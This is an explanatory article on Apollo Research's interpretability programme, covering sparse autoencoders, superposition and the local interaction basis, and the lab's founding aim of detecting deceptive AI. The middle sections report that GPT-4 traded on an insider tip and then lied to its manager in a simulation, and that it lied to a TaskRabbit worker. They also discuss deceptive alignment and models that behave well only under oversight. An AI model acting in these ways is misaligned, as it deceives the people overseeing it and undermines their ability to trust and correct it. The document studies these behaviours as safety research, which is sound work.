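# Apollo Research's interpretability programme, from end-to-end sparse dictionaries to parameter decomposition

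## Activations, weights and sparse autoencoders: the background

Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation that started work in London in May 2023 to detect deception in AI systems. One of its teams tested how models behave, and its interpretability team studied what happens inside them. Over the next two years, the interpretability team developed a series of methods for splitting a trained neural network into parts that a person could understand. Two of these, the local interaction basis and sparse autoencoders trained end to end, work on a network's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition work on its weights, the numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. By the time stochastic parameter decomposition appeared in June 2025, its developers had moved to the company Goodfire,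 which has since applied a successor method to a small language model.

### Weights, activations and output probabilities

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and gives the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. A layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and usually applies a nonlinear function. The most important one here is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, a neuron (a single unit) with weights 2 and −1, no bias and a ReLU computes 6 − 4 = 2 when it receives 3 and 4, and outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 4, it computes 2 − 4 = −2 and outputs 0.

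The 2 and the −1 in this example are weights, which stay the same for every text. The numbers that come in and go out are activations, which change from token to token. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the weights to a program's source code and the activations to the variables the program holds while it runs. All the activations at one point in the network form a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the main such vector is the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its result.

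The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. To test a reconstruction of part of a model, interpretability researchers substitute it for the original and measure how much the loss rises.

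The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and an altered copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the original from the copy is 0.51. The divergence does not depend on which token actually came next, so it is a natural test of whether an altered model still behaves like the original, including its mistakes.

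### What mechanistic interpretability tries to recover

Training sets a neural network's weights, and knowing all of them is almost no help in understanding how the network does its job. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the procedures the network has learned. A much-cited success concerns a small transformer that had learned modular addition (adding on a clock face). It used Fourier transforms (sums of waves) rather than adding and carrying as people would, and the researchers understood this only after they had taken the network apart.

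*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides such work into decomposing the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses. Apollo's methods mostly address decomposition.

Neurons are the obvious parts of a network, but they make poor units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

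They also use arithmetic to show why training can favour a neuron that fires for more than one kind of text. Suppose four kinds of text occur equally often, each with its own correct next token, and a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that kind perfectly but has to give the other three next tokens equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the model always has two candidates left, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69.

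Most of the field works with a different explanation, in which the natural units are features, or directions in activation space, and a neuron looks polysemantic because it picks up parts of many features. This is partly a matter of coordinates. Two features at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, make both neurons polysemantic, but no information is lost and rotating the axes separates the features again. The harder case is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition to the definition, that a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to within a set tolerance.

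### Five features in a plane

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the standard demonstration. Their toy model takes a list *x* of feature values, compresses it with a weight matrix *W* into a shorter list, and tries to restore the original:

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ (*W* with its rows and columns swapped) measures how far the compressed vector points along each of those directions, and the bias *b* is then added. The researchers gave the model five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions, and varied how often the features were zero. When every feature was always active, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When features were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept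 all five, arranged in a pentagon.

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Its five features, A to E, are arrows of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. The table gives the five read-outs for three inputs, before and after applying a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU.

| Features on | A | B | C | D | E |
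|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A, after bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| A and B, after bias and ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and C, after bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference and the bias removes the small positive remainder. The bias also lowers the true signal from 1 to 0.69. A network can recover some of this loss by making its arrows longer. With arrows 1.2 times as long and a bias of −0.45, the output is 1 again for a feature at full strength, but only 0.28 for a feature at half strength.

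The scheme fails when A and C are on together. Their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along B, so the read-out shows B, which is off, and misses both A and C. No decoder could fix this, because B alone at strength 0.62 produces the same activations. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the five features is independently on for 10% of inputs, two or more are on together about 8% of the time. The ReLU is also essential, because without it the same toy model never represents more features than it has dimensions.

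The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions on which it acts. In the example, *W*ᵀ*W* is a five-by-five matrix, but its rank is two because *W* maps every input into a plane. A rank-one matrix measures how much of one direction is present in its input and outputs that amount along one direction. The pentagon's *W* is a sum of five rank-one matrices, one per feature, and Apollo's weight-based methods would later decompose it in this way.

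It is less clear how much of this carries over to real networks. The room for superposition certainly grows fast with size, since a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a product of their set-up, in which features were independent, and later work supports this. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), features for the twelve months, whose correlations form a ring, lie on a circle when the model has few dimensions and move into opposite pairs when it has more.

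### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model the directions are there to be inspected. In a trained language model researchers have only the activations, and must work out both which directions exist and which of them are on. For a known set of directions this already looks impossible (five unknowns from two numbers, in the pentagon), but knowing that only a few are on at once makes it solvable in many cases. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on this. An SAE is a small separate network with one hidden layer, trained on the activations of a model that itself stays frozen. Written out in the standard form that Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, take as their baseline, it has an encoder and a dictionary:

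*c* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*)

*â* = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*d*ₙ + *b′*

Here *a* is the activation vector at some layer. The encoder, with weights *E* and bias *b*, turns it into *n* coefficients, where *n* is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Each coefficient says how strongly one dictionary entry *d*, a direction of length one, is present. The weighted sum of the entries, plus a second bias, is the reconstruction *â*. Training minimises

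loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + φ(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero. φ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The entries have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by using tiny coefficients on very long directions. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain above zero, much as the negative bias does in the pentagon. For example, if an SAE with one entry has to rebuild the number 2 and φ is 1, the best output is 1.5, because moving closer to 2 would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error.

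L0 measures the resulting sparsity as the average number of dictionary entries active on one input, regardless of how strongly they activate. If one token activates 40 entries and another activates 60, the L0 over the two tokens is 50. A low L0 with a low reconstruction error means that the SAE reconstructs activations accurately from few entries.

Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods for the same problem, but chose the SAE partly because it is weaker. An exact solver might find features that the model's own layers could never extract, whereas an SAE is about as good at extracting features as those layers are.

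### From toy data to language models

The method came from work that predates Apollo. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. Only a few directions were active at a time, some were more common than others, and some were correlated. They then trained an SAE on these activations and compared each true direction with the closest entry in the dictionary. To their slight surprise, the SAE recovered the true directions as long as the penalty was within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still worked almost perfectly.

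The results on a real, six-layer language model were less clear. There were no known directions to compare with, so the team used indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same entries, and often they did not. Sharkey later called these results underwhelming and suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. The team took up this problem in a brief follow-up in April 2023, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*.

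Two papers then applied the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Sharkey, by then at Apollo, supervised the work. To score a feature, the team had a language model describe the texts that activate it, then predict its activations on other texts using only that description. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five features of one dictionary ranged from 0.57 (the number 5, with some personal names) down to −0.11. On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions and two older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly vanished in the last.

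Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on eight billion of its activation vectors. One entry responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the entry and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds in a similar way. A dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different random start, contained a very similar entry (correlation 0.91).

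Both groups also tested whether the features affect the model's output by using ablation, which means removing or scaling down part of a network and seeing how its output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues subtracted an apostrophe feature from the residual stream, the token whose score fell most was "s", which follows the apostrophe in words like "let's". When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The ablations are better evidence than the descriptions that the model uses these features, because an SAE trains only on activations and could pick up patterns in the text that the model never uses. The sensible effects on the output are evidence against that, at least for the features tested. Bricken and colleagues say they picked theirs because they were easy to analyse.

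Neither paper established how many features there are to find. Bricken and colleagues noticed that a larger and sparser dictionary breaks up an existing feature into several more specific ones, rather than simply adding new ones. The resulting features point in similar directions, and each covers a smaller share of the data. Braun and colleagues point out that this process, called feature splitting, could in the limit end with a separate dictionary entry for every input. Goodfire later cited the lack of a natural stopping point among its reasons for decomposing weights instead.

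## 2023: Apollo's plan to detect deception by looking inside models

Apollo's starting team included Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had run the early sparse autoencoder experiments at Conjecture. Marius Hobbhahn, the director, decided to found the organisation in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. He and his colleagues wanted to tell whether an AI system was deceiving the people in charge of it, and thought watching its behaviour would eventually not be enough.

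### The founding argument

Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing Apollo Research*, gave their reasons on 30 May. The argument has five steps:

1. Many catastrophic scenarios involve deception, in which a model looks aligned (seems to want what its developers want) but has other aims and conceals them.
2. Many remedies depend on first being able to detect this.
3. Sufficiently capable models will be able to fool every behavioural test.
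4. Auditors will therefore need some "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internals.
5. Interpretability tools did not yet work well enough on the strongest models, so Apollo would develop them separately from its behavioural tests and combine the two later.

Detecting deception comes before remedying it because people need a way to tell whether a remedy has worked. With a good test for deception, researchers can try an alignment method, measure the result and try again. Lawmakers can see concrete failures, and developers have evidence for deciding whether to release a model. In a late 2023 interview for Cognitive Revolution, *AI Deception, Interpretability, and Affordances with Apollo Research CEO Marius Hobbhahn*, Hobbhahn gave the example of chatbots trained by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This training might remove a harmful tendency or only hide it, and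 a working interpretability tool could show which.

The case for the plan rests mainly on the claim that capable models will fool every behavioural test. Hobbhahn and colleagues stated this as an expectation and did not defend it at length. If it is true, passing a behavioural test is no evidence that a model is honest. Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive and that honest models always pass a certain test. If deceptive models pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 2%. If deceptive models always pass, the chance stays at 10%, no matter how many such tests the auditor runs. The argument therefore depends on whether models will ever recognise tests that reliably.

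In Apollo's best-known behavioural result of 2023, GPT-4 played a stock trader in a text-only simulation. The trader receives an insider tip, knows that using it is wrong, and is under pressure to make money. In many runs, GPT-4 traded on the tip and then lied to its manager about why. Apollo's researchers could follow its reasoning because it wrote that reasoning out on a scratchpad. When they removed the scratchpad, the model deceived less often but still did so sometimes, and the researchers no longer had any reasoning to read. Hobbhahn stressed that the team had deliberately searched for a situation like this, so the result shows that such deception is possible but gives little indication of how common it is.

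Hobbhahn and colleagues also called detection the most important and tractable step towards solving the problem, and Apollo Research (2023) used nearly the same words in a shorter announcement on its website. In the comments on the longer version, a reader, M. Y. Zuo, asked why, and nobody from Apollo replied. The five steps support calling detection important, but give much less reason to call it tractable, since Apollo expected behavioural tests to stop working and conceded that interpretability did not yet work where it was most needed.

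Tristan Hume, who helped fund Apollo that summer, wrote in a comment on its grant application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, that outsiders could make progress on this research without much computing power. Hobbhahn argued in the interview that researchers can test hypotheses quickly because they can read every activation in a network and ablate any part of it. He expected interpretability to be useful on the strongest models within a couple of years, though he did not know how expensive it would be. These are reasons to think the research could move fast, but they don't show that it would make it possible to detect deception. By the end of 2024, Apollo's *18-month update* described its first deception detectors as not reliable enough on their own.

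Under Apollo's theory of change, academics and other labs could use its research even if Apollo never gained access to the strongest models. With access, Apollo could audit models for their developers and warn them about strategic deception. Its staff would also advise governments and demonstrate dangerous capabilities in controlled settings. They hoped this would force developers to show that their models are safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. The team promised that if its tools turned out to be inadequate, it would say so publicly and argue against building and releasing potentially dangerous models.

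Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that good audits would, at best, turn alignment from a problem that people must solve at the first attempt into one where they can fail and try again. They did not claim that their plan would make advanced AI safe. One commenter, Jordan Taylor, doubted that a test could find convincing evidence of deception early enough for people to react. Another asked what should happen after a test found a dangerous capability, and Sharkey agreed that people had neglected the question.

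### What Apollo meant by deception

Apollo's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (September 2023) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to make a person or another AI believe something false in order to achieve some goal. This includes GPT-4 lying to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a captcha, but not a pathological liar telling many people unconnected lies. Apollo considered more consistent and better planned deception to be more strategic.

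Apollo defines an AI as aligned when its goals match those its designers intend or endorse. A deceptively aligned AI has misaligned goals and uses strategic deception to pursue them. Apollo expected such a model to behave well when it perceives a lot of oversight and badly when it perceives little. Apollo gives the example of students who pretend to care about a subject until they have passed the exam. A model that lies to its users because its designers secretly told it to is not deceptively aligned, since it is doing what its designers want.

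The term "deceptive alignment" came from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and others, who defined it in relation to a model's training. Apollo widened the definition to cover everything that shapes or oversees a model, including monitoring after release, because it expected the line between training and use to blur. Apollo also allowed for models whose goals change with context, so a model could be deceptively aligned in some situations and not in others.

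These definitions refer to a model's goals and to what it attempts, and behaviour is only indirect evidence of either. Apollo described a misaligned model that always behaves well because its designers' controls would certainly catch any bad behaviour. Nobody could distinguish it from an aligned model by watching it under those controls, but designers with perfect interpretability tools could. Apollo would still call the model deceptively aligned, even though it had fooled no one.

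Apollo also posted *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* on the forum LessWrong, where one reader argued that the well-controlled model deceives nobody and so falls outside Apollo's own definition. Another pointed out that a misaligned AI could use deception to reach its goals without hiding those goals. Apollo had considered defining deceptive alignment as deception about one's own misalignment, but decided against it because it was unclear whether this would include a model that hides a dangerous capability in order to pass a safety check.

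A more serious objection concerned systems that deceive people without any strategy, such as a robot hand that learned to fool its human raters and simulated organisms that evolved to behave differently during evaluation. A tool that looks for an intention to deceive would miss these cases. One author, giving a tentative personal opinion, replied that such deception would matter less as models came to understand what people want from them. Another agreed that unintended deception could be important to prevent, but wanted to keep the term "deceptive alignment" for a narrower class of cases.

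### Two interpretability bets

Apollo announced two lines of interpretability research. One was a new unsupervised approach, in which researchers would not have to specify in advance which concepts to look for. It led to the local interaction basis, which Apollo published in May 2024. The other continued existing work on superposition, mostly with sparse autoencoders.

Hobbhahn and colleagues reported promising early experiments on small models but said it was too early to tell whether the methods were robust or would scale. They intended to run larger experiments soon and "fail fast", so they could either commit more effort or abandon the approach.

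They also wanted to benchmark interpretability tools on problems with known answers. A tool might have to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) or recover a known algorithm from a network's weights. The relationships it reports might also have to predict correctly what happens when researchers intervene on the network. Such benchmarks would have helped the Conjecture team in 2022, which had no known features in a real language model to check its results against. Apollo Research (2024) listed no such benchmark among the interpretability work in its first-year review.

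In the interview, Hobbhahn described how he hoped people would eventually use the finished tools. Before release, a compute-intensive analysis would search the model's weights for harmful plans or ideas, which developers might then be able to remove. A check that needs less compute would run while the model was in use. In a bad case, the compute-intensive analysis would have to run on every input.

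This work required access to other companies' models. In July 2023 Apollo Research (2023) published a security policy that described several ways to give auditors access. Auditors could work in a guarded room at the developer's offices, on computers with no outside connection. Developers could run Apollo's tools themselves under supervision, or the two sides could use a protocol that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights. Hubinger, who also funded Apollo, thought that a small lab might struggle to get access to the best models, and that this would slow the agenda substantially.

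### The team and its money

Apollo listed eight people as its starting team, noting that Millidge had left on good terms for another opportunity and that Jérémy Scheurer would join a few months later. In a 2023 recruitment post, it named Lucius Bushnaq and Braun as running the interpretability work, with advice from Sharkey, and planned to hire one to three more researchers for that team. Mikita Balesni and Scheurer ran the behavioural evaluations.

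Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a June grant of $1,535,480 to an organisation that would focus on interpretability and detecting deception. Apollo reported about $500,000 more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from other donors. Together, this paid for about a year with the existing team of six technical staff. Apollo compared its funding with the $10 million that Redwood Research, another AI safety lab, had started with.

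Apollo applied on Manifund, a site where selected grantmakers give out donors' money, for about $600,000 to hire three more researchers. Hubinger and Hume gave $300,000 between them. Hubinger wrote that Apollo's agenda was close to the one he would have designed himself, and disclosed that he had mentored Hobbhahn.

Several commenters on the application worried that Apollo would grow too fast. Marcus Abramovitch also found it expensive per person, and Austin Chen asked whether it could spend so much money productively. Apollo replied that it was limited only by the number of experiments its staff could run, and that it could always pause hiring. It then grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months.

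Apollo later reported more trouble with money than with speed, though the worry about speed was reasonable. Fundraising took much more of its leaders' time than they had expected, and some people it wanted to hire or keep went to industry, where salaries were several times higher. Open Philanthropy later gave another $2,178,700 for general support, and by then described Apollo as an organisation that develops evaluations, with interpretability as one of three areas of focus.

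### Six months without publication

Hobbhahn and colleagues had written in their announcement that interpretability research was strongly positive for safety on balance, though they thought it might also speed up AI progress. Hobbhahn said in the interview that anyone who understands a model's internals well enough can almost certainly use that knowledge to build better models, and that the only question is how much better.

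Apollo's security policy addressed this worry by classing every project as public, private (open to all staff and perhaps some outsiders) or secret (open only to named individuals). New projects started as secret, and anyone who wanted to share one more widely had to make the case for it. By default the director decided, in consultation with whoever had proposed the project. Apollo chose this strict starting point because nobody can take back a publication.

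Under this policy, Apollo kept its new interpretability approach private. It invited people to apply to work on the method but withheld a description from the recruitment post. In its Manifund application, Apollo had promised results from the technical work by the end of September 2023, but it shared none of its interpretability work for the first six months. Public work on sparse autoencoders continued, and the study by Cunningham and colleagues came out that autumn.

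In its review of the first year, Apollo Research wrote that working without outside feedback had been more harmful than it expected, and that it was unsure whether the decision had been right given what it knew at the time. Another problem, according to the review, was that the team had tried to develop a new theoretical framework and a technique based on it from scratch in about nine months, which made it hard to check the parts separately and delayed any sign of whether the whole thing worked. Secrecy probably made this worse, because outside readers might have caught mistakes in the theory before the team built on it. The secrecy may not have protected much either, since the local interaction basis gave mostly negative results. By December 2024 Apollo Research reported that it had begun sharing work earlier and had found this beneficial, although its later norms still put every new project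 at the strictest level by default.

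## 2023 to May 2024: the loss-landscape framework and the local interaction basis

In May 2024 Apollo published a theory of why neural networks are hard to interpret and a method based on it, the local interaction basis (LIB). LIB is probably the "new unsupervised approach" that Hobbhahn and colleagues had announced a year earlier. The announcement neither named nor described the approach, but Bushnaq and Braun, who ran the interpretability work that Apollo kept private in 2023, also led the work on LIB. Bushnaq had begun its theory before anyone else joined the project, and Braun led the development of its code.

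### Weights that can change without consequence

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, which they call degeneracy. In the simplest case, found in every ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream. Attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer, are degenerate in a similar way, because two of their weight matrices affect the output only through their product.

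The individual weights are therefore a mixture of numbers that matter and numbers that could just as well have been different. Researchers can work around the two cases above, but Bushnaq and colleagues expected trained networks to contain much more of this slack, and thought that a description without it would be easier to understand.

Their reason came from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of how models with redundant parameters learn. It treats every possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. This is the loss landscape. A network with a lot of slack sits in a broad basin, since its weights can move a long way before the loss rises. The learning coefficient λ measures how broad the basin is. If *V*(ε) is the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then

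λ = d log *V*(ε) / d log ε, as ε goes to 0

So *V* shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ. Suppose a model has two weights and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂². The settings with a loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only *w*₁² and the other weight has no effect, they fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. In both cases 2λ is the number of weights that affect the loss. 2λ need not be a whole number. A single weight with a loss of *w*⁴ has a λ of ¼, so it counts as half a parameter.

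Counting free directions one at a time can also be misleading. With a loss of *w*₁²*w*₂², either weight can move away from zero without raising the loss, but only if the other stays at zero. The low-loss region is a cross, and the effective number of parameters is one, whereas counting both weights as free would give zero.

Singular learning theory predicts that learning favours solutions with a low λ and that these generalise better to new data. The predictions apply directly only at the lowest point of the landscape and in the limit of unlimited data, and real networks rarely reach that point. In one of two changes to address this, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of an altered network and those of the original. For a language model, KL divergence may suit better. The original weights are always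 a minimum of the behavioural loss, and two networks with the same average training loss but different mistakes no longer count as equivalent.

Their other change was to keep ε at a finite size, so that differences small enough to be noise do not count. Twice the resulting coefficient is the network's effective parameter count, which depends on ε. For example, with a loss of 0.01*w*² + *w*⁴, the two terms are equal when each is about 0.0001. Well above that level the weight counts as half a parameter, and well below it as a whole one. Bushnaq and colleagues left open how to choose ε, and suggested that it should depend on the researcher's question.

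### Where the slack comes from

They identified three structures inside a network that create slack, as a starting point and not a complete list:

- Dependent activations. If one neuron's activation always equals the sum of two others, the next layer can read that neuron or read the other two instead. Each such dependence frees one weight for every neuron in the next layer.
- Dependent gradients. A gradient measures how much an output changes when something earlier in the network changes slightly. If no later layer responds to some direction, the weights that write along it can change slightly without affecting the output.
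- Synchronised neurons. If two ReLU neurons are on for exactly the same inputs, the network can mix them together and undo the mixing in the next layer.

Two neurons are enough to show how synchronisation hides structure. Suppose a network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, that always have the same sign, and adds up the outputs of two neurons:

*A* = ReLU(2*x* + *y*) and *B* = ReLU(*x* + 2*y*)

Both neurons are on when the inputs are positive and off when they are negative. The table compares this network with a second one that uses ReLU(3*x*) and ReLU(3*y*) instead.

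| *x*, *y* | First network: neurons | Output | Second network: neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 9 | 3, 6 | 9 |
| −1, −2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, −1 (never occurs) | 3, 0 | 3 | 6, 0 | 6 |

The two networks give the same output on every input that can occur. Each has six weights, four into the neurons and two out of them, but the output is always either 0 or 3*x* + 3*y*, so only the two coefficients matter. The weights can therefore change in four independent directions without affecting the output, which matches the general rule that *n* synchronised neurons create up to *n*² free directions.

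The second network is easier to read, because each neuron handles one input and two of the connections are zero. Bushnaq and colleagues proved a general version of this for fully connected ReLU networks. Apart from the rescaling that every neuron allows, each free direction that comes from dependent activations or synchronised neurons allows a representation with at least one more pair of non-interacting variables. This was the main theoretical reason to hope that removing slack would reveal sparse connections. The proof assumes exact dependencies, which the team did not expect to find in real networks.

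The last row of the table shows that what counts as slack depends on the data, which limits the idea. For dependent activations, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that training usually penalises large weights, which pushes unused ones towards zero, so the network doesn't respond to variation absent from its training data. The same penalty doesn't help in the two-neuron example. The squared weights add up to 12 in the first network and 20 in the second, so the penalty would favour the first, which is harder to read.

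Bushnaq and colleagues also argued that training should favour networks made of separate modules. Free directions in one module cannot interfere with those in another, so a modular network's parameters can vary more without changing the loss. They conceded that this holds only if other things are equal, and that there might be many more non-modular solutions. Based on this argument, they proposed looking for modules by dividing the network where the sum of the logarithms of the connection strengths is smallest.

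### From theory to an interaction graph

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned part of the theory into a working method. LIB targets dependent activations and dependent gradients, and leaves out synchronised neurons. It relies on the fact that a weight's influence on the output is the activation it reads multiplied by the gradient at the place where it writes. If activations and gradients are independent of each other, and layers are independent too, researchers can look for slack in activations and in gradients separately, one layer at a time. The team described these as strong assumptions. The method has five steps:

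1. Choose the layers to study, for example those before and after each attention block.
2. At each layer, run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the activations vary along them. Drop the directions with almost no variation and rescale the others to equal variance.
3. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, compute the Jacobian for every input. This is a table of gradients showing how strongly each feature in the next layer responds to each direction in the current one. Stack the tables and take their singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by the strength of the response. Turn the axes to these directions (the singular vectors), drop those that get no response, and scale the rest by their importance.
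4. Measure how strongly each feature affects each feature in the next layer, using integrated gradients.
5. Draw a graph with the features as nodes and these interactions as edges.

Written as a formula, steps 2 and 3 turn the activations *f* into new coordinates:

*f̂* = Λ^½ *V* *D*^(−½) *U* (*f* − mean of *f*)

*U* and *D* hold the directions and variances from PCA, and *V* and Λ hold the singular vectors and squared singular values from the Jacobians. In the two-neuron example, PCA keeps two directions, because both *A* + *B* and *A* − *B* vary. The output always responds equally to *A* and *B*, so *A* − *B* has no effect on it, and step 3 drops that direction, leaving one feature, *A* + *B*.

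Integrated gradients solve a problem with ordinary gradients, which describe only small changes. Suppose that a feature is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, and so equals 6. The gradient with respect to the first activation is 3, and multiplying it by the activation gives 6. The same calculation for the second also gives 6, so the two together claim credit for 12. Integrated gradients average the gradient while both activations grow from zero to their actual values:

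attribution = *f*ⱼ × (average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂*F*ᵢ/∂*f*ⱼ at α*f*)

Here *f*ⱼ is the earlier feature and *F*ᵢ computes the later one. Each activation now gets 3, for a total of 6. The team then took the root mean square over all inputs so that positive and negative effects did not cancel.

To measure how sparse the interactions were, the team removed edges, weakest first, and recorded how many the network needed to perform nearly as well as before. They searched the graph for modules with the Leiden algorithm, an existing clustering method. They also tried a "global" version of the basis, which aligns each layer with the network's final output instead of the next layer. In two parts of one small network, the global version needed 131 and 82 edges, against 133 and 82 for LIB. They kept LIB because it needed less computation.

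### Modular addition and images

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with PCA alone, which shows how much the Jacobian step adds. They began with a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Other researchers had already worked out how such a model computes its answer, so the team knew that good features should be waves of a few frequencies. They trained five copies from different random starts on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and all five reached perfect accuracy.

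LIB was better than PCA at leaving out features that the model never uses. In the layer between attention and the following neurons, the team counted about 14 apparently irrelevant features with PCA and 3 with LIB across the five models. They counted by inspecting the graphs by eye and called this a rough measure. PCA also kept many unused features in the final layer, but that is easier to avoid by running PCA after the next matrix multiplication.

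LIB's features were not clearly purer than PCA's. Among each layer's top ten features, the team counted those for which a single wave explained more than 90% of the variance. LIB had 74 across the five models and PCA had 68, but LIB's lead came entirely from one model, where it had 13 and PCA had 5. In the other four, PCA had 63 and LIB had 61. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across attention in all five models, but across the layer of neurons in only three. The search for modules separated the frequencies well in one hand-picked model, after the team had adjusted a setting, and was unreliable in the others.

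Results were better on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The team trained five networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. These were weak classifiers, with accuracies between 46.6% and 48.4%, compared with 41% for a much simpler method using only the pixels. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers in every network. In the network the team described in detail, 25 edges between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

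LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several. The team measured how often each direction ranked a random picture of one kind above a random picture of the other, which would be 50% by chance. The final-layer direction scored 93.2%, close to the full model's 94.6%. The animal or vehicle label explained only 54% of the variation along this direction, so it might have had a second function. To test this, the team set the feature to its average value for the correct category, and the model's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some gain was likely because the intervention gives the model part of the answer, but the result shows that the network uses the direction to distinguish the two groups.

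### Language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to two pretrained language models. Tinystories-1M has one million parameters and writes simple stories. GPT2-small has 85 million parameters, 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. On GPT2-small, the Jacobian step took about 24 GPU hours, though it used only 512,000 tokens, compared with 51 million for the PCA step.

The first four LIB directions in the middle of GPT2-small tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. One marked the first position, one grew steadily with position, and two rose and fell in waves. PCA found nearly the same directions, and researchers already knew that GPT-2 stores position in this form.

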